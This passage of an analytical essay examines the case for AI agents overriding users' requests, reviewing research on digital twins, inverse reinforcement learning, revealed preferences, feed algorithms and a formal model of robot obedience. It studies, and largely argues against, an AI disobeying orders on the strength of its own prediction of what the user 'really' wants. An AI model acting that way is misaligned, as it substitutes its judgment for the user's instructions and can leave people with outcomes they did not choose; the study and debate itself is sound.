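Another approach is to give an unmodified model a great deal of information about one person, creating what researchers call a digital twin. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a transcript and predicts how that person answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes and circumstances.

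Claude's predictions were right 69.4% of the time with interviews and 60.4% with only demographic facts, such as age and political orientation. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this figure, reasoning that a model can't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. This gives normalised scores of 0.87 with interviews and 0.76 with demographics. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites 0.83 and 0.74 from an earlier version of the study.

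Another group built digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions and released the data as Twin-2K-500. The twins predicted answers to held-out questions with about 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again. If an agent could predict its user's wishes this well, its predictions would be a serious alternative to her instructions.

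Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The twins' accuracy was again respectable at 74.8%, with partial credit for near misses. But twins built from only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, a model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The researchers also measured, for each of 164 outcomes, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

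### How a high score can contain nothing about the person

The 88% and the 0.20 can both be right, as a hypothetical survey shows. Suppose that 70% of people answer "yes" to each question, and that people repeat their own answers 80% of the time. A program that always guesses "yes", with no information about any individual, will be right 70% of the time. Its normalised score is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, so someone could advertise it as almost 88% as accurate as the people themselves. A score like that could mislead a hospital hoping to predict an unconscious patient's wishes, or the designer of a shopping agent.

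Calculating a correlation for each question shows when a program gives everyone the same answer, because such a program cannot rank people. But correlation doesn't show whether the predicted ratings are too high or too low. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from richer data might answer 3 and 5. The second pair puts the two people in the right order, yet both pairs are off by one point on average. An agent could use the second kind of twin to decide which of two users is more patient, but to decide whether its own user will tolerate a four-hour layover, it also needs to predict how patient that user is.

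The most direct check is to compare a model with a guess that ignores the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) does this for four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the studies by Peng and colleagues. Its guess for each participant is the average of the other participants' answers to the same question. This guess beat the language model in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. Park and colleagues report a similar comparison, in which the language model easily beat a guess based on the most common answer to each question.

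| Test | Language model | Same guess for everyone | People repeating their own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, as Ahn and colleagues scored it | 72.7% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| New studies by Peng and colleagues, best version, as Ahn and colleagues scored them | 75.8% | 76.9% | Not measured |
| Park and colleagues, interviews | 69.4% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |

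The scoring rules differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row. A fairer measure than the normalised score is the share of the gap between the uninformed guess and people's own consistency that a model closes. In the invented survey, always guessing "yes" closes none of the gap. Models given interviews closed half of it (10.1 of 20.2 points), and those given both interviews and survey answers closed two-thirds. Models given only demographics closed about 5%, although their normalised score was 0.76. For Twin-2K-500 the share is negative, meaning the model did worse than the uninformed guess.

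So the interview-based predictions do contain information about individuals. Park and colleagues also confirmed this by comparing the predictions with those of a model that had no information about the person. Predictions from interviews and surveys matched the real person 73% of the time and this generic model 64% of the time. Predictions from demographics matched the person 61% of the time and the generic model 75% of the time.

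### When information about a person helps

The two projects differ partly in how closely the information about each person bears on the questions. Ahn and colleagues could examine this in Twin-2K-500 because participants had answered some questions twice. They split the difference between each person's answer and the average answer into a part that persisted and a part that changed. About 61% of the variation persisted, so people were not just answering at random and better predictions were possible in principle.

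Only a tenth of the persistent variation between people came from some giving higher answers than others across the board. The rest was specific to particular questions, much as someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

Asking someone a question was far more useful for predicting their later answer to the same question than asking them hundreds of other questions. The model did better where the record was probably more relevant. Its question-specific predictions explained 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about policies that participants might support, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions about other things.

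The interviews may have worked better because they often touched on the survey's subjects. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Kinzinger and Hartmann also got much better results than Peng and colleagues by building twins from a long-running German household survey, which has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. On 183 held-back questions, the best correlation was 0.590 and the best accuracy was 78.8%. Those questions came from the same survey as the answers used to build the twins, whereas Peng and colleagues tested their twins on separate studies on a wide range of subjects.

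Missing information is only part of the explanation. Ahn and colleagues also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same records. In Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.4% of the variation around the average answers, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model missed, though the statistical model had the considerable advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to each question. Most of the language models Ahn and colleagues tested were also older than the one Park and colleagues used, but on the new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

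Fine-tuning did not fix the problem either. In the two datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning on human answers, the model recovered less of the question-specific variation afterwards. Park and colleagues, by contrast, raised a smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by fine-tuning it, but they trained it on other people's answers to the same questions used in the test. Training on behaviour helps most when it covers the question at hand, which is consistent with Chiron's small lead in unfamiliar domains and the mixed results of Oh and Gobet's models on new experiments.

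An agent that uses the traveller's past bookings to choose her next flight has the best kind of evidence, because those bookings are close to earlier answers to the same question. Its evidence would be much weaker if it inferred her tolerance for layovers from her age, politics and taste in films. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for repeated choices than for new ones. But a user who often makes the same choice can also give clear instructions about it, because she knows from experience what tends to go wrong.

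### Predicting answers and predicting choices

Most of these tests measure how well a model predicts people's survey answers. The General Social Survey, the German household survey, most of Twin-2K-500 and 23 of Chiron's 29 domains consist of what people reported about themselves. Chiron's other six domains use labels or statements that come from people's own writing. A survey answer is a stated preference, belief or habit, so a model that predicts it well has predicted what someone will say.

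For this reason, the results give less support to the argument for overriding requests. That argument rests on doubt that people's words are good evidence of what they want, and a forecast of their words is open to the same doubt. If the traveller would say in a survey that price matters most to her, a perfect model of her survey answers will predict that answer, however often she pays extra for a short journey.

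The best predictions of individuals also relied on what people said. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues talked about their lives for two hours, and when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is evidence that a person's own account is informative. The study does not show that behaviour is a better guide than words, because the agents built from the interviews had no record of behaviour.

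Park and colleagues also tested the agents on choices with real money at stake. Participants played five economic games that involved, for example, sharing money with another player or deciding how much to contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined, which was not a statistically significant difference. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants who played again two weeks later came within 0.21 of their earlier choices, with a correlation of 0.90, so their choices were not random. The two-hour interviews and long surveys had helped the model predict people's opinions, but they did not measurably improve its predictions of what people would do in the games.

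The predicted choices tended to be closer than people's actual choices to the ones that would earn the player the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how those values translate into behaviour when incentives change. Peng and colleagues found a related tendency in their twins, which gave more rational answers than people did and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. An agent built on such a model might overestimate how sensible its user is and choose purchases accordingly.

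Centaur, by contrast, predicts choices people made, mostly in short laboratory tasks, using each participant's previous moves in the same task. Results like Centaur's support the claim that a model can learn how someone plays a game from their earlier moves. None of the systems described so far was tested on whether it could predict a consumer's purchases better than that consumer's instructions to an agent do.

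### Inferring motives from everyday activity

An agent that understood why its user did things might handle new situations better than one that only predicted what the user would do. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motives from what they do on their computers. Their software takes screenshots for at least four days, and a language model turns these into plain observations, such as which tool someone used or what they asked a chatbot to change. A second model groups each day's observations and proposes motives that would explain them. It then groups the daily results in the same way to find motives that recur across days.

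A single observation can support several explanations. Someone doing administrative chores may be overcommitted if they have also volunteered for extra duties, or procrastinating if they have several urgent projects unfinished. The software can consider both explanations because it groups the same evidence in different ways. In one case, an existing method recorded that a participant used an online timer during work sessions. The new method inferred that he turned to such tools after tasks had piled up, and that the tools did not always get him working.

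Zhao and colleagues asked nine participants to rate statements about themselves from both methods on a scale from −3 to +3, for 174 ratings in all. The inferred motives averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, while the plain observations averaged −0.37. The observations scored higher for accuracy, at 1.72 compared with 1.30 for the motives, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample. One person in a later part of the study said a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion.

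These ratings show that people recognised themselves in the statements, but not that the statements were true. Psychologists have long known that people will accept general descriptions of personality as accurate accounts of themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also give reason to doubt that people can always check claims about their own motives. Zhao and colleagues did not use the inferred motives to predict later choices, a test that would not have relied on participants' opinions of those motives.

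A second evaluation tested whether the motives were useful. An agent named Dawn used inferred motives to propose ways to help 12 other people with tasks they were already doing, such as writing a report. Another agent made proposals using only facts about the task. Participants rated Dawn's proposals higher for meeting their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and rated the two agents' proposals equally useful for the task itself. For a student who seemed to switch to social media when her work felt uncertain, Dawn proposed splitting a report into small steps with scheduled breaks, while the other agent proposed an outline. Participants could turn down either agent's suggestions, so the study supports using inferred motives to offer help, but it did not test acting on them against a request.

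Some of the mistakes came from the short period of observation. One participant objected that the software had watched her only during spring break, so its conclusions described who she was that week. More data would not have fixed another mistake. The software had recorded that a researcher spent time cooking with friends and inferred that this conflicted with his research, to his detriment. He agreed that the two competed for his time, and he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much, but then decided that the conflict was not a problem.

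## Why a predicted choice may not be what the person wants

Suppose an agent could predict every choice that its user, a man on a diet, will ever make. It would know that he will eat cake if someone serves it to him, but not whether it should order him any. According to premise 3 of the argument for overriding requests, the agent already knows from this prediction what he really wants. He might disagree, if only the next day, and predicting his eating more accurately would not show whether he was right.

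### Reading preferences from choices

Economists had good reasons for treating choices as preferences. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand without referring to satisfaction, which nobody could observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. To be consistent, she shouldn't buy the other basket on a day when she could afford both. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that if her purchases never contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, an economist can construct a utility function, which scores every basket so that she always bought the highest-scoring one she could afford.

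Afriat's result means that she shops as if she were maximising the score, not that she has any such score in mind or that a higher one is better for her. That hardly matters when forecasting the demand for butter, but it matters a great deal when using the score to decide what she should get.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the same reasoning to sequences of actions, such as the turns a driver takes. A common version assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(*αv*), where *v* is the total reward they can expect from it and *α* measures how reliably they pick the best one. The software then searches for the reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that makes the recorded actions most probable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this work and a very similar method that economists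 have used since the 1980s. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

Even if people always choose rationally, more than one reward function will fit their choices. For example, adding a bonus to a driver's reward function for the turn that leads into a certain town, and a matching penalty for leaving the town, doesn't change her best route because the two cancel out. No record of her trips can therefore show whether she likes the town. But if roadworks sent that turn somewhere else, the bonus and penalty would no longer cancel, and the original and modified reward functions could predict different routes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this ambiguity is a property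 of the model, so a better estimation method would not remove it.

Researchers usually get round the problem by fixing the reward for one action in advance. A study of people reading serial fiction online, for example, set the reward for giving up on the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. Alternatively, observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards up to a constant.

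### Separating goals from mistakes

These remedies work only if people choose rationally, apart from some randomness. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents the person's goals, and a "planner" *p*, which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is *p*(*R*), the planner's output given those goals. The observer has to infer *R* from behaviour alone, but different combinations of planner and goals can produce the same behaviour, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both equal 12.

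Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows everything the person would do in every situation, and so can predict them perfectly. They then prove that any reward function is compatible with that behaviour. Their one-line proof, which they call trivial, is that for any goals there is a planner that ignores them and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

This matters to an agent even in less extreme cases. Suppose a slice of cake gives Ruth 10 units of pleasure now and 15 units of discomfort later, but when she decides whether to eat it, she counts later discomfort at half its size. Tom has no such bias, and cake gives him only 7.5 units of discomfort later.

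| | Pleasure now | Cost later | What they compare when deciding | Result on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 15 | 10 against 7.5, so she eats it | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Tom | 10 | 7.5 | 10 against 7.5, so he eats it | 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 |

An agent that had watched both of them eat cake a hundred times could safely predict that they would eat the next slice. If it ordered them cake on that basis, the order would be good for Tom but bad for Ruth. A person who counted later costs at a quarter of their size and suffered 30 units of discomfort would also make the same choice. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that observers cannot tell a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled one. It proposes active intervention, rather than more observation, as the remedy.

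The agent could tell Ruth and Tom apart by offering each of them a slice for delivery next month. The pleasure would then be in the future too, so if Ruth discounts everything in the future by half, she compares 5 with 7.5 and declines. Tom compares 10 with 7.5 and accepts.

Another person, Clare, suffers only 7.5 units from a slice, as Tom does, but can imagine only half the pleasure of food that isn't in front of her. She eats the cake on the table (10 against 7.5) and declines the one for next month (5 against 7.5). Ruth makes the same two choices, but her mistake is eating the cake, while Clare's is turning it down. We can tell from their behaviour that each of them is inconsistent, but not which of her two choices she would stand by. Further experiments might separate Ruth from Clare, but by the theorem, other pairs of goals and biases would fit the new results as well.

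### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this would not work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, these three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest:

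- the person wants nothing and simply behaves that way;
- the person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and always succeeds;
- the person wants, at every moment, to avoid what they are doing, and always fails.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the absurd explanations contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation also has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that details like these make any sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

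Simplicity provably cannot distinguish a set of goals from its exact opposite. Any sensible account of a person includes their goals and a planner, which turns those goals into choices. If we reverse both, the person hates everything we thought they loved and reliably picks the option they like least. The reversed account makes identical predictions, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

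People constantly judge that someone is acting against their own wishes, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest this is because people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, which they did not learn from observation alone.

Not everyone shares these assumptions, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which answers to the Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In these choices, someone might take a certain $30 over a chance at $40, but go for the $40 when neither prize is certain. An agent that sees this has to decide whether the person values certainty or has made a mistake. Ellis and Huang, whose lotteries included the same choices, could predict the pattern without settling that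 question.

This result still seems to matter when developers start from language models, even though these models have presumably picked up many shared assumptions from human writing. People have written a great deal about diets, temptation and regret, so a model can recognise that a dieter may regret the cake. An agent that overrides requests because it ranks behaviour above words would therefore still need people's words to work out which of their behaviour to take seriously.

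### Building the mistakes into the model

Researchers can also specify in advance the kinds of mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for a bias called hyperbolic discounting. They were concerned about people like someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

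Under hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they take the $100 instead.

Evans and colleagues applied this to people walking across a small map to get lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but knows that the donuts would tempt her, so she takes a longer route that avoids them. The software calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience are, given the path a person took. If Alice knew that she was passing up an identical donut shop nearer to where she started, she probably wanted to reach the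 cafe. But she cannot have wanted it enough to resist the donuts on the way.

In one of their examples, the same person makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking the long route to the cafe on the other. The software estimated a 59% probability that this person prefers the cafe. Under a standard model that left out the bias, the inferred preference was for donuts, and the detour could be explained only as random error. The researchers showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% said the person prefers the cafe.

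With a margin of error of seven points, that 54% could easily be an even split. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated temptation as the best explanation for the walker's route. But when 71 other people saw a single trip without that background, they more often suggested a mistaken belief or an ordinary preference. One thought the walker didn't know about a closer donut shop.

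The walkers were all fictional, so the software's answers could be compared only with human opinion. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. They also built the most important judgement into the software, which takes a person's preference to be what the person values before discounting. If they had programmed it with Clare's failure of imagination instead of Ruth's impatience, it could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour.

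A wrong assumption can also be hard to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of choice is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own. In the driving task in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), a driver who overlooks a patch of ice because she is watching the cones may take the same path as one who enjoys skidding. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes unlimited attention, so it might infer that she values driving on ice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier methods for modelling people's errors assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, which is wrong for anyone still finding out what they like.

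Inference works best when researchers can safely assume part of the answer. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' mistaken beliefs about where to serve. They could do this because they could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win. No assumption about what a person wants from lunch is equally safe. Rawat and Rust report relatively little work so far on inferring the goals of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether they chose badly because they couldn't work out the best option or because they believed something false.

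### What people's clicks reveal

Social media companies have acted on something like premise 3 for years. Their software predicts which posts a user will click on, reply to or linger over, and shows those posts first. Many users regret the time they spend there. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this could happen even if a platform's owners wanted only to make its users happy, so the obvious explanation, that the companies care more about advertising than about their users, is not the only possible one.

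"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive side that always wants one more item if the last one was tempting, and a thoughtful side that decides whether to visit the platform and when to leave. Once the user is on the platform, the thoughtful side can act only when the impulsive side doesn't want another item.

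The model has four quantities. Each item is worth *v* on average to the thoughtful side while its interest lasts, and *W* is the value of doing something else instead. After each item, the thoughtful side remains interested with probability *q*, and the impulsive side insists on another item with probability *p*. The user's average session length and net benefit are then:

- items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
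- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user is enjoying the visit, and the second covers the time when they would rather have left. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, for example, the model gives these results:

| Feed | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original feed (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Feed that stays interesting for longer (*q* = 0.83, *p* = 0) | 6 | 3 |
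| Feed that is harder to put down (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Feed that is as hard to put down as the user will tolerate (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.71) | 7.5 | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from five items to six cannot tell from that number alone whether its users are better or worse off. If it keeps responding to longer sessions by making the feed harder to put down, it will reach the last row, where users get nothing out of their visits. If it then goes one step further, they will quit, which the company won't expect because its figures had been improving.

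*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can convert behaviour into preferences without some psychology, just as a submarine's crew cannot convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance without some physics. More data alone won't help. The paper cites an audit of two Facebook algorithms. The one that ranked posts pushed down those by friends of a different race, or of a different religion in a parallel study in India, although users said that they valued these posts just as much. The algorithm that suggested new friends did not show this pattern. People choose friends more deliberately than they scroll, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

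A larger study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), asked 806 Twitter users about the tweets an algorithm had picked for them. In February 2023, participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. They then went through the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

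The users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average). They rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The selected tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Anyone judging by usage would have concluded that the algorithm was a clear improvement, but the users' own ratings did not support that conclusion.

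The effects are modest, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also does not show that what people say they want is always better for them or for others. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mainly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

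*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of behaviour might be misleading the algorithm. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, and a correlation of −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The second correlation was clearly negative for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans, though it was slightly positive for Republicans when the study was repeated.

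People's likes and reposts generally fitted their values. Their replies fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative (−0.07), probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The study had usable engagement data from only 149 people and did not test whether the replies caused the mismatch. Still, if someone replies angrily to a post and the software then shows them more posts like it, the software has correctly predicted their behaviour but treated their anger as a sign that they want such posts.

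Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for some behaviour than for others. Comparing several flights and paying for one is more like following an account than sending a quick reply, so a traveller's bookings are decent evidence of what she wants from a flight. The hours she spends looking at pictures of beach resorts are much weaker evidence that she wants to go to one.

### Which preference counts

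Kleinberg and colleagues assume that their user's thoughtful side should prevail, and most people would probably agree with them about the potato chips. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason for this assumption in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. He described one drug addict who hates his addiction and wants to resist his craving, and another who is happy to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Both take the drug every day, so a model trained on their behaviour would make the same prediction for both, but only the willing addict is acting as he wants to.

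Second-order desires sometimes show up in behaviour, as when Beth takes a detour around the donut shop. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine another case, a snack lover who buys only small bags of Doritos because they can't stop eating once a bag is open. When a "smart" pantry takes over the shopping, it detects how quickly the Doritos disappear and orders large bags, then more of them. The pantry has correctly learned the person's appetite but removed the limit that small bags placed on it.

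An instruction to an agent can be the same kind of arrangement. A person who tells a shopping agent on Sunday to order only small bags may well expect to want more by Wednesday night. If the agent overrides the instruction because past behaviour points to large bags, it serves the appetite that the instruction was meant to control. But people also give instructions in weak moments. An order for six large bags at two in the morning may conflict with what the same person would want on reflection, and a record of earlier restraint would then be a reason for the agent to check.

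Frankfurt's account doesn't settle every conflict between desires, though. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, so they have no special authority over the others. Someone brought up to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may wish not to want it, and it is far from obvious that a helper should favor that wish over the desire for the pleasure.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid the question of which desires are the true ones. They count one option as better than another for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as how far in advance the person decides, neither option counts as better. An observer may discard choices that someone made under a misunderstanding. For example, an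 agent could ignore a man's bookings of early flights if it had evidence that he made them in the false belief that early flights run on time.

This standard gives an agent little guidance in the cases where it might consider overriding someone. Ruth eats the cake when it is in front of her but turns it down when choosing a month ahead, so by this standard neither eating nor abstaining is better for her. To favor one, the agent would have to show that she was confused on one of the two occasions, which it can't do from her choices alone.

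Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On that view, economists can recover the inner chooser's preferences by correcting for the shell's errors. But psychologists have never found such a chooser, and there may be no such preferences to recover.

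Infante and colleagues consider a diner who picks cake when the cafeteria displays it first and fruit otherwise. Economists tend to assume that with full information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, this person would prefer the same one regardless of the display. But someone could know all the facts, reason flawlessly and still feel more like cake when they see it first, so correcting a person's errors would not necessarily produce a single preference.

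Their objection applies only to conflicts that would remain once everyone had the facts, such as those between a quiet life and an exciting one, or between money and time. The man who books early flights, by contrast, has made a factual mistake, and the traveller doesn't know that a hotel at the layover will cancel out her saving. An agent can be right about what such people would prefer if they knew the truth, and it can check by telling them the facts.

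*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion in AI research. It argues that people's values are often too different in kind to measure on a single scale, so their preferences can be incomplete without being irrational. A woman choosing between a job near her parents and one she would find more interesting may not rank either above the other, and a small raise in one salary might not settle it. A utility function fitted to her past choices would rank the two jobs anyway, because it gives every option a number. The paper proposes that developers align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than with preferences. For an assistant, these would include standards for how to treat someone who is undecided.

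The traveller may be in that position when she asks for the cheapest flight. She may not decide how much an hour of her time is worth until she sees a short flight for $900 next to a long one for $650. Before then, the agent could correctly predict which ticket she will choose, even though she does not yet prefer either one. The order in which the agent lists the tickets might also affect her choice as much as the order of the dishes affects the diner's.

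## When disobeying an order gives the person a better result

The undecided traveller has no settled preference for an agent to get right. A traveller who knows what she wants could still order the wrong ticket by misreading a fare table or typing the wrong month. According to premise 4, an agent with a better estimate of what she wants would get her a better result by acting on that estimate. Computer scientists have tested this claim with mathematical models, which can show exactly what must be true of the person and the machine for disobedience to give the person a better result.

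### A robot that learns from orders

In the model by Milli and colleagues, a person and a robot go through a series of rounds, each with several options. The robot can see each option's features, such as a ticket's price and duration. An option's value to the person is a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows the weights. In each round, she orders the robot to pick one of the options, and the robot then picks that option or a different one.

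Her orders follow the usual choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning. The probability that she orders a ticket of value *v* is proportional to e^(*v*/*β*), written here so that a higher *β* means more mistakes. If two tickets differ in value by 2, she orders the better one 88% of the time when *β* is 1 and 73% of the time when *β* is 2. As *β* approaches zero she stops making mistakes, and when it is very large she orders almost at random.

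Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is how much more value, on average, the person gets from the robot's choices than she would if it did what she ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any advantage has to come from the rounds in which it disobeys, which are the cases that matter for premise 4.

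The best possible robot starts with a range of candidate weights, updates their probabilities after every order, and picks the option that is best under their average. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys is never negative. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person never makes a mistake.

To see why, suppose first that every order she has given, including the latest, was the best option under her true weights. The robot can then rule out any weights under which one of those orders was not the best. The latest order is the best option under all the weights that remain, so it is also the best under their average, and the robot obeys.

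Now suppose she sometimes makes mistakes. As she gives more orders, the robot's estimate approaches her true weights, as long as these were among the candidates. It can then recognise an order that doesn't fit them and pick something better. In the long run it obeys her only when her order is the best one available. People who make many mistakes eventually gain the most from the robot, but they wait longer because each of their orders is less informative.

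This proves something like premise 4, but only under generous assumptions. For example, it assumes the person's weights never change. If her priorities do shift, the robot will tend to treat her new orders as mistakes until she has given several.

Under the formula, people also rarely make large mistakes. With *β* at 1, a person choosing between two tickets orders the worse one 45% of the time if they differ in value by 0.2, but less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5. Real people can make the same large mistake every day. Ruth, for example, eats cake because she underestimates the discomfort that follows, but this robot would conclude that she is right to eat it.

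### A model that leaves something out

Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten options per round and ten features that mattered to the person. When they left some of those features out of the robot's model, it obeyed less often than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but it still outperformed blind obedience.

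A small example shows how badly an omission can go wrong. Suppose an agent's model of travellers contains only price and duration, and there are three flights:

- $600 and 20 hours;
- $700 and 24 hours;
- $800 and 28 hours.

The second flight is exactly halfway between the other two on both features, so at least one of the others will score as well or better under any weights the agent tries, even ones that favour high prices. If the traveller orders the $700 flight because it stops in the city where her sister lives, the agent will treat the order as a mistake, however often she repeats it. If the model included the stopover city, some weights would make that flight the best option, and the agent could learn them. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

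They also recommend estimating the weights differently, with a maximum likelihood estimator. It picks the weights that make the person's orders so far most probable, without any starting assumptions about which weights are likely. After one order, it picks weights that favour that order, if any exist. A robot that uses it is therefore at least as likely to follow a first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights. The theoretically best robot may disobey the first order, because its starting assumptions can outweigh a single order.

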